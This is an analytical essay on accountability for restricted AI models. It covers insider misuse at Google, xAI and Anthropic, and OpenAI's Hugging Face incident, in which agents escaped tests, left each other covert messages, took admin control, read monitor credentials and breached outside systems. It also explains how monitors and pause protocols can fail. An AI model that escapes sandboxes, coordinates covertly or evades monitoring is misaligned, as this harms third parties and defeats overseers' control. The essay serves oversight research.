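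The access system logs the researcher's instructions and the model's answers and actions. The security department is accountable for keeping the log complete, and an automatic alarm should record any gap. When the project ends, a reviewer compares the log with the project's stated purpose and signs a note of the findings, even if there are none. The signed note makes the reviewer accountable for missing anything obvious. If a company assigns nobody to read its logs, it will probably learn of misuse from an outsider.

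Access may also have to end early. Anyone on duty in the security department should be able to suspend it at once, but restoring it should require the approving manager's signature, because a careless restoration may do far more harm than a needless suspension, which usually loses a day's work. The suspension has to reach everything the researcher set up, including access keys, modified copies of the model and agents working on her behalf. The person who carries it out is responsible for making sure that list is complete and should show a failed login from each item as proof.

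A company that cannot easily tell its users apart will struggle to withdraw access from only some of them. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end foreign nationals' access to Mythos and to Fable 5, another of its strongest models. Anthropic complied within hours by shutting off commercial access generally, and only selected American partners kept theirs. The quick response is reassuring, but the general shutoff suggests, though the report does not establish it, that the company had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality.

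### RAND's security levels and later standards

How strict these steps should be depends on whom they are meant to stop. The usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published in 2024 for the research organisation RAND. They described five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights:

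- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as national intelligence agencies.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

The scale let companies state a goal that outsiders could understand, but it concerns theft. A developer could reach level 5 and still leave an employee with a valid login able to misuse a model without safeguards inside the company.

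Developers and regulators have since written their own standards, which cover more kinds of attackers. Delaney and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to guard against insiders and against models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly calls for safeguards that withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside or outside the company.

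Anthropic has been more candid about what it cannot yet do. Its ASL-3 security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, and the company explained in its February 2026 risk report that stopping them would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give the example of an employee who collaborates with a foreign intelligence service. A company can thus meet its own standard without fully covering insiders, whom RAND includes among its level 3 attackers. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judged that measures across the industry were probably insufficient against states and advised the industry to learn from nuclear and biological research.

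### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding's case is the best-documented insider theft at an AI developer, because it went to trial. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential designs for the chips, networks and software in its AI data centres. He uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. According to a 2025 indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 files. They described infrastructure and were not a restricted model, but someone could use the same method to copy anything else their job lets them access.

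The control on copying failed. Ding used a valid account to move confidential files to a private one for almost a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that he had meanwhile been promoting a start-up in China and that, according to prosecutors, an intern used his identification card to make him seem to be at the office.

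A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of economic espionage but left the theft convictions in place. He found that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

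Each of those carried a maximum of ten years, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months, plus two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) put the fine at $2,500, but Business Today (2026) put it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

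Ding's lawyers argued at trial that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but broad access is still a problem for any developer. The more people can open a file, the harder it is to claim that the company guarded it or to find out who took it. The trial concerned only Ding's guilt, so it did not decide whether anyone at Google should have caught him earlier.

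### The changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 somebody at xAI misused their permission to change Grok's instructions. According to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat, an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt on the social network X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and received a discussion of those claims. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

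xAI confirmed that the change had bypassed a control. It had a review process for edits to the prompt, and "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", it said in a statement that Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted. A review that an employee can go around is closer to a custom than a control. The company promised to make unreviewed edits impossible and began publishing the prompts.

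xAI did not name whoever had made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observed that it also did not tell the public what had happened to the staff involved. xAI may have disciplined someone privately. But it had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an earlier episode that February, according to The Decoder (2025), so whatever it did after the first episode had not prevented a second.

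Grok was a public product, and users noticed the change within hours. If someone altered a few lines in an internal coding model's prompt to make it overlook one kind of security flaw, the change could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

The third case is less certain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it two weeks earlier, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the supplier.

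One member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in with that person's credentials. The members still had to find the model, and they guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, which supplies AI training services, according to Fortune (2026). They had not used the model for cyberattacks, and they still had access at the time of Bloomberg's report.

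Two controls seem to have failed. A contractor's login gave access to a model that the contractor's job presumably did not require, and strangers used it regularly for two weeks without anyone cutting them off. VKTR noted that nobody had publicly identified the group, and Anthropic's statement did not name the contractor or the supplier.

Anthropic's disclosure in August about contractors at data-labelling firms probably concerns the event Bloomberg reported, since the month and the length of use match. But Anthropic described contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain a key, whereas Bloomberg's source described outsiders who used one contractor's access.

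The Ding and Mythos cases also show that a credential does not prove who used it. Ding's badge records would have placed him in an office while he was in China, and the contractor's account logs would have looked like a contractor at work. To prove who did something, a company needs to tie the account to the person using it, for instance with a physical key and an approved device. It also needs someone to ask why an account is being used in ways that are unusual for its owner. The Grok case had the opposite problem, because xAI could presumably find out whose account had changed the prompt but never said who was held responsible for the change.

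### AI agents as insiders

When an agent works through an employee's account, the log becomes even harder to interpret because it records her actions and the agent's under the same name. This is a practical reason to treat agents as separate insiders, each with its own identity, a written purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a version of this for American government agencies and contractors. The government judges people who seek security clearances against common guidelines and continues to vet them afterwards, and Pistillo and colleagues want it to treat AI models similarly. Agencies would test each model adversarially in the setting where it will be used, monitor it continuously and decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies it from access. An agent that secretly tried to reach a restricted tool, lied about its actions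 or interfered with its own monitoring would lose its permissions pending a formal review.

Delaney and colleagues ask developers for related facts, such as whether a model can widen its own access and how much of the code it writes goes into use without human review. They also recommend letting a model try to break the controls with the access it has in daily use, which would be a fairer test than any questionnaire for human applicants.

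The comparison with employees is weaker in other respects. A person's past conduct is evidence of her character, but a model may behave well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. A developer can also run a thousand copies of a model at once, and a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. For that reason, a model should not count as the second person in a two-person authorisation, least of all when the request comes from another copy of itself.

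An agent cannot bear consequences, so a person has to answer for it. Pistillo and colleagues do not say who. The natural choice is a named employee who sets the agent's task, has the right to stop it, and answers for how she uses both powers. If the agent starts other agents, they should remain in her name and get no wider permissions. If she changes jobs, their access should stop until somebody else accepts responsibility for them. In August, Anthropic reported an incident in which agents following old instructions skipped permission checks and deleted other jobs. Under such a rule, there would at least have been a named person to ask.

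An employee may be unable to read the thousands of actions her agents take overnight. Blaming her for each one would make her a scapegoat without fixing the problem. She should answer for her own choices, such as setting an open-ended task or ignoring a warning, while the accountable officer answers for the monitoring and the default permissions. The records have to show which of them made each choice.

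Companies have so far been more willing to accept blame collectively than to assign it to individuals. After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, the company said, "We're approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone" (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The statement was generous to the testing partner whose systems were involved, but it does not identify who, on either side, should have checked that the test machines had no route to the internet.

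### What tight access costs

Safety researchers need some of the most dangerous permissions. Besides testing helpful-only versions, they examine the weights to study how a model works. Anthropic also deliberately trains models to deceive or commit sabotage, to see whether its monitoring catches them. A rule that made access harder as danger rose would therefore slow safety research more than product work. Apollo Research, whose staff helped write the memorandum, argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to a model's internals because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

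Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for outside defenders to find security flaws. According to Anthropic's figures, partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview between April and late May 2026. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Most of the vulnerabilities the partners found may still have been awaiting repair, but each week that defenders go without access leaves some flaws for attackers to find first.

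Employees who use a restricted model all day for coding will not fill in a form for every question. If the company requires it, some will evade the rule by sharing logins or keeping old permissions in case they need them again, and the log will then list the wrong people. Very narrow access also leaves fewer employees in a position to notice abuse, as Stix and colleagues warned.

Whether the company can reverse an act is the best guide to how much delay to accept before allowing it. Staff can have standing permission to query the safeguarded version, with logging and occasional review, because the company can end that access in a minute. Using helpful-only versions and fine-tuning justify approval for each project, with an answer promised within a day so that nobody has a reason to go around the process. Changes to the instructions of a widely used model need a second person's approval every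 time, but that takes minutes. Copying weights should be slow and rare. Most researchers can study them on the developer's own machines, and the few who need a copy should expect to wait.

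## From first alarm to decision when a model escapes

Developers set access rules before running a model to limit what it can do. If the model gets past them, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and whether that person can stop it. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and a monitoring tool had raised an alarm two weeks before it.

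The fullest account of what those employees did is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026. METR and another research firm, Redwood Research, also investigated, but at OpenAI's request they looked only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The evidence for what happened in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. The company's admissions are fairly credible because they reflect badly on it, but the report leaves some important decisions unexplained.

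### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The first signs came from training runs. By 26 May, agents had begun using a shared internal service, meant to supply them with software, to leave each other messages and to reach the internet without permission. An internal team observed both behaviours at about that time. OpenAI's account of that month does not identify the team or describe what it did next. The researchers in charge of a run could presumably have stopped it. The leaders of incident response do not seem to have learned what the team had seen, or at least not what it meant.

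On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They found that agents in the test were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

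OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, since the test was supposed to produce hacking. They also did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. Knowing this would have made the decision easier, but OpenAI discovered it only in July.

The word "advised" matters for accountability because the person who gives advice may not be the one who decides. OpenAI's account of the day does not make clear whether the on-call staff or the researchers running the test had the authority to stop the run. If the on-call staff had it, they let the run continue. If the researchers had it, they let the run continue just after receiving expert advice to carry on.

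The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They shut the service down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

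By then the matter had reached people with the power to stop much research, and they had stopped some of it. But according to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detection and response. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. The leaders evidently treated the incident as a software flaw and fixed the flaw. If they had known about the May and June observations, they would have had reason to ask whether the models had learned to look for such routes.

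The research model that later did most of the damage was in training while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and created a new message board the same day.

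Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face came on 19 July. It concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack, so the discovery was partly luck. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible, and disclosed the incident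 publicly on 21 July.

In those last two days, the right people acted within hours of getting the evidence, but the company had taken almost eight weeks to get it to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. This makes the delay more worrying, because the company's alarms might have become less reliable within another few weeks.

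On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI has partly conceded this, writing that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which OpenAI's own alert came first and its staff made the call. The monitoring worked, though late, if the report is right, but it failed altogether if OpenAI learned of the escape from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on any of this. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company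 for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

### Locking away the research model

After 20 July OpenAI had to stop a model as well as a test. The model was an internal prototype that only a few employees used and the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits helped it in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

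By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the prototype's family of models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. However, OpenAI says all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives ended on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a version saved during training) that staff had overlooked because it was rarely used. The company then put the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began rekeying them.

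Nine days is a long time to spend finding every copy of a model with so few users. A developer that wants to do this faster needs a register of its restricted models, including checkpoints and derivatives, and a named person who keeps it current. Without one, the developer has to rely on staff members' memories to confirm that it has shut down every copy.

Quarantining one model also doesn't remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found credentials and code from the earlier activity in a part of the service that anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access. That model, which was related to OpenAI's next major release, Astra, could have repeated much of the damage even if the prototype had already been quarantined.

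### The new rules for raising an alarm

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that a response may need people from the alignment, safety, security and model training teams. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and in August it announced that it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour.

The protocol starts with severity triggers, which are kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate even if no one has been harmed. OpenAI's examples are attempting to get around a boundary, coordinating without authorisation between agents or between separate runs, and circumventing another organisation's security. Each severity level is to have its own required response.

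An automated system does most of the monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The aim is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and whoever receives one can end the experiment.

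The safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when someone needed a reason to stop the test. If everyone meets both targets, a dangerous run should last no more than about an hour after the system first detects the problem.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause rule covers likely violations of critical security boundaries. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to evaluations, when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds an estimated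 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research environments.

In the last part of the protocol, OpenAI committed to specifying which teams must take part in a response and clarifying who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Its May *Frontier Governance Framework* had not assigned these powers to any of the officers it lists.

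### The June alert under these rules

The table applies the protocol to the alert of 27 June.

| Step | What happened in June and July | What the protocol calls for | Where it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Responders saw agents coordinating and moving through the network | Escalation, because both resemble OpenAI's listed triggers | Somebody still has to judge how severe the behaviour is |
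| Notification | A security tool alerted on-call staff | Notice within 30 minutes, and a page at any hour for the worst cases | The 30 minutes is a target |
| Pause | On-call staff advised letting the run continue | A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Staff might decide that no critical boundary is at risk |
| Response team | Leaders did not grasp the agents' communication | Safety, security and research staff all take part | A list of teams does not identify who decides |
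| Restart | Cyber tests resumed two days after the shutdown of 5 July | Approval by someone with written authority | That person may not know what the model has learned |

On this reading, the run should have stopped on 27 June. The responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so nobody could have dismissed the alert as a false positive, but someone could still have classified it as minor. An on-call engineer who believes that hacking is normal during a hacking test could reach the same conclusion as in June, and the 30-minute limit would never apply. The severity triggers therefore matter more than the time limit, and they should be specific enough for an engineer to apply without guessing what the agents are doing.

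The mix of teams might have helped here, because someone from alignment or research might have known about the May observation and recognised the same behaviour. Two sightings a month apart in different kinds of run would have been hard to dismiss as one odd test.

Stopping the run would not have been enough, because agents in other work used the same service and the prototype had already trained in an environment that sometimes rewarded escape. A pause in June would have given OpenAI two weeks to discover this, but only if someone had kept the tests off until they had an answer. The decision to restart on 7 July was therefore at least as important as the failure to stop on 27 June, and OpenAI has explained it less.

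### What happened when the alarm worked

A second escape tested the new system on 20 September, when a research model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The response was far better than in July. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

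California gives a less flattering account, alleging that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Both accounts could be true, since reading an alert doesn't stop a run. If they are, the team exceeded its 30-minute limit by about an hour and a half, assuming, as seems likely, that it treated unauthorised internet access during training as a critical violation. The allegation is unproven, but OpenAI could answer it by publishing the time when someone ordered the run to stop.

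OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome that summarised the company's November account of its safeguards. The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI has since tried to rely less on quick human reactions. On 29 September it recommended that developers use alerts that call an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November it introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job from the models it uses. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the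 system running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. Once somebody revokes it, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds.

The design has two sensible features. The check takes place where the models run, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a working off switch. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. In November this refusal rule already covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. A monitoring model can also send the order to stop, so in principle a run can end while staff are asleep.

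But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have had a perfect off switch and still not used it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also noted that OpenAI had not published independent tests of the system, the number of jobs it had stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The number of false alarms will matter a great deal because, if most alerts are false, tired staff will learn to clear them quickly and the new burden of proof will become a formality.

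OpenAI ran the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so it knew what the monitors had to catch. The replay also cannot show what people would have done with the alert, and they had already received one in June, two weeks before the breach.

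METR may provide a better test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run under an agreement announced in November. METR's findings are still to come.

The rules for restarting remain the weakest part. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the work is acceptably safe. It could make clear why a job was restarted and who was responsible for that decision. However, in September OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

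*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a search for published standards that specify what must be true before a developer resumes work. Apart from RAND's levels for protecting weights, the search found mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level", which don't specify who decides what is acceptable. The search relied on an AI model and may have missed something. Earlier, according to the post, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that had got around its sandbox, then restored access some weeks later. One proposal the post discusses would require stronger evidence to resume work than to pause it. That seems right for a model that has escaped once, because the people who want it back will usually be more numerous and persistent than those who want it off.

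### When an outside company runs the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own infrastructure, so it had no contractor to share the blame. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* added the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and noted that all three had reported incidents months after they happened. Neither publication lists Google, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google had no comparable incident or had not disclosed one.

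Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including one kept for internal use, had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack only eight days after it ended, but the victim had already announced the intrusion. These delays are therefore weak evidence of which company is more willing to disclose. It would be fairer to compare how long each waited after its staff first understood what had happened.

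Anthropic promised to treat the fixes as its own responsibility even though a testing partner was involved, which is the right starting point. The developer knows better than anyone what the model can do, decides whether to remove its safeguards, and can cut off access from its own end. The developer's accountable officer should therefore answer for the model wherever it runs, including to the organisations the model harms.

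An officer at the developer should remain accountable when a contractor runs a test, because she can refuse to supply an unsafeguarded model until somebody has shown her that the contractor's machines are isolated. The strongest objection is that she may be unable to see the contractor's network, so it seems unfair to hold her accountable if the contractor leaves a test machine connected to the internet. But she would be answering for her decision to supply the model, and the contractor should answer to her for keeping the machines as it described them.

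Contracts could settle most of the practical questions in advance. Suppose a testing firm notices on a weekend that an agent has reached an outsider's server. The firm's staff need the right to stop the run immediately without asking the developer, and the name of someone there who will answer the phone. Both companies should have to sign off before the run restarts. The contract should also specify who will notify the server's owner, because each company may assume the other is doing it. A small firm that depends on the developer for most of its income may hesitate to report an embarrassing escape, so the contract should explicitly require it to report within hours and give it some protection from losing the work if it does.

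### Telling the people affected

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports on earlier cases, introduced a process for disclosing such incidents. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* described three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed timetable.

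OpenAI puts cases that may require notifying a third party on the track without a deadline, because a hurried announcement could reveal an unrepaired flaw or accuse the wrong model. As a result, the process has no firm targets for incidents in which a model may have harmed someone outside the company, although it has them for incidents that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI should not wait until it publishes an incident to warn the victim.

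The number of unpublished cases is in dispute. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The escapes were not all successful attacks, and many may have harmed nobody. By those figures, roughly two in three stayed private because somebody at OpenAI decided they should or let it happen by default.

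International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The affected site was apparently a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI apparently did not tell the Australian government until September, which would be at least two months later. By contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, on the same day that OpenAI found the connection.

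Whether anyone at OpenAI handled the Australian case badly depends on when an employee first realised what the models had done. The company spent the months after July reviewing its models' past activity, and a spokesperson said in October that it had continued this review and notified affected organisations. If the review uncovered the access in September, the notice may have been prompt, and the failure was in monitoring the models in June. But if an employee saw it in June or July, somebody either decided to wait or did not know whose job it was to tell a foreign government.

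The new protocol would at least make someone responsible for notifying affected parties, since that is one of the decisions it is meant to assign. Whoever is responsible could send the notice before the investigation is finished. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face when they had little more than a set of credentials and a suspicion, and this was enough for the two companies to compare evidence. A similar message to officials in Canberra, with the site's address and the dates of access, would have let them search their own logs while the June entries were still there.

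## Secret teams and the leaders above them

An alarm about a restricted model is of little use unless it reaches someone who knows the model exists. In a sensitive team, few people may know, and they may all report to the same manager. The problem is worst with the chief executive, who can access every secret project and decide who else can.

### What is publicly known

The public evidence concerns offensive cyber testing, classified government work and work on unreleased models. Only a few OpenAI employees used the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic's staff use the unreleased Model 2 heavily, so an unreleased model isn't always kept within a secretive team. Offensive testing is partly public. Anthropic names its Frontier Red Team, and OpenAI has described the ExploitGym tests in some detail.

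Most of the evidence on classified work comes from the government customer's side. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to scan for exploitable flaws, and a model has reportedly been fine-tuned on military data. Developers presumably need some staff with security clearances to support such work, but these reports do not show how many cleared staff they have, which models those staff handle or what their colleagues know about the work.

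The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Stix and colleagues in 2025, states that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Developers have disclosed more since then, often after something went wrong, but they describe models and incidents much better than they describe teams. This lack of information is no reason to assume that a developer has a covert unit, because a developer without one would also have nothing to publish about it.

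### Fewer leaks and fewer witnesses

Compartmentation reduces leaks because each additional person who knows a secret might reveal it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the published secrecy rules of a small AI alignment company, quantifies this risk. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* people keep it with probability *p* to the power *n*. For 30 people, that probability is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. At 95% each, a team of five would keep the secret 77% of the time.

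By the same arithmetic, a small team is less likely to discover misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each colleague has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting an engineer's misuse of a model. The chance that at least one colleague does so is 79% with 30 colleagues but only 23% with five. People in a small team see more of each other's work, which raises each person's chance of noticing. But they are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because they share a manager, who may have picked them and may be their only source of information about the project's purpose.

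Secrecy also makes it harder to check a suspicion. An engineer who sees a colleague's agent scanning a phone company's network might normally ask a friend in the legal department whether the company had agreed to the scan. If she isn't allowed to mention the project, she can ask only the people working on it, one of whom may be responsible for the scan.

### How Conjecture decided who could know

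Conjecture wrote its policy to stop staff from spreading ideas that could make AI more capable. The policy mainly covered accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other policies. Its rules did not govern access to a dangerous model, but they were unusually specific about who may know something and who decides.

Each secret project had an exact list of the people who knew about it, and the list could include outsiders. Staff could discuss a private project with defined groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the employees of another research organisation, and a public project with anyone. Each secret or private project needed an access document that listed who knew about it and which facts they could share more widely. Ideally, employees who had no need to know would not even learn how many secret projects existed.

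One person, the infohazard coordinator, had access to everything. Conjecture gave this job to Connor Leahy, its chief executive, and named three colleagues to succeed him in a fixed order. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. A member who wanted to bring another person into a secret project consulted the project's leader and then gave the whole team a chance to object. Leahy settled any disagreement and could veto even a unanimous choice.

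Relaxing secrecy was harder than imposing it. Every member of a project and the coordinator had to agree before it could move from secret to private. To make a private project public, the members had to agree unanimously and win a strong majority among trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still recruiting when it published the policy. These defaults suit a company that mainly fears leaks. If a developer applied them to restricted models, they would also help an employee hide misuse inside a secret project, because the employee could obtain secrecy almost on request and then block its removal.

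The policy had no separate body to hear appeals. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior executives, would be fired immediately, and Leahy alone decided whether a leak was deliberate. He had to make his verdict transparent to the others who knew the secret, so his reputation was at stake. If Leahy himself came under suspicion, the next person in the order of succession would judge him, and the company might ask outsiders to review the case. Conjecture deserves credit for planning for an accusation against its chief executive, but the judge would presumably have worked for him, and the outside review was optional.

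Under another rule, staff by default shared information about secret and private projects verbally and kept it out of writing where possible. This leaves fewer documents to leak, but it would be a serious mistake for a restricted model because an investigator would have to rely on people's memories to establish who approved what.

Conjecture recognised that secrecy is emotionally hard on employees, and that those who are stressed or isolated are more likely to break it. It considered giving some secret projects a trusted person who would offer emotional support and know the outline of the work but not the technical details. Someone in a similar position could also hear concerns about misuse, if she could take them to somebody outside the project.

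### Who oversees the Pentagon's most secret programmes

The United States government has long kept programmes secret from most of its own officials and has had to decide who must know about them anyway. Its special access programmes restrict access more tightly than other classified work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017).

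FAS describes three levels of secrecy for these programmes. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is classified, but the Pentagon must still report it to Congress. A "waived" programme is exempt from the normal reporting requirement, and only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees may hear about it. The US Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) differs slightly on waived programmes, allowing access to the chair, the senior minority member and the staff directors of each defence and intelligence committee, within that committee's role, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approves others.

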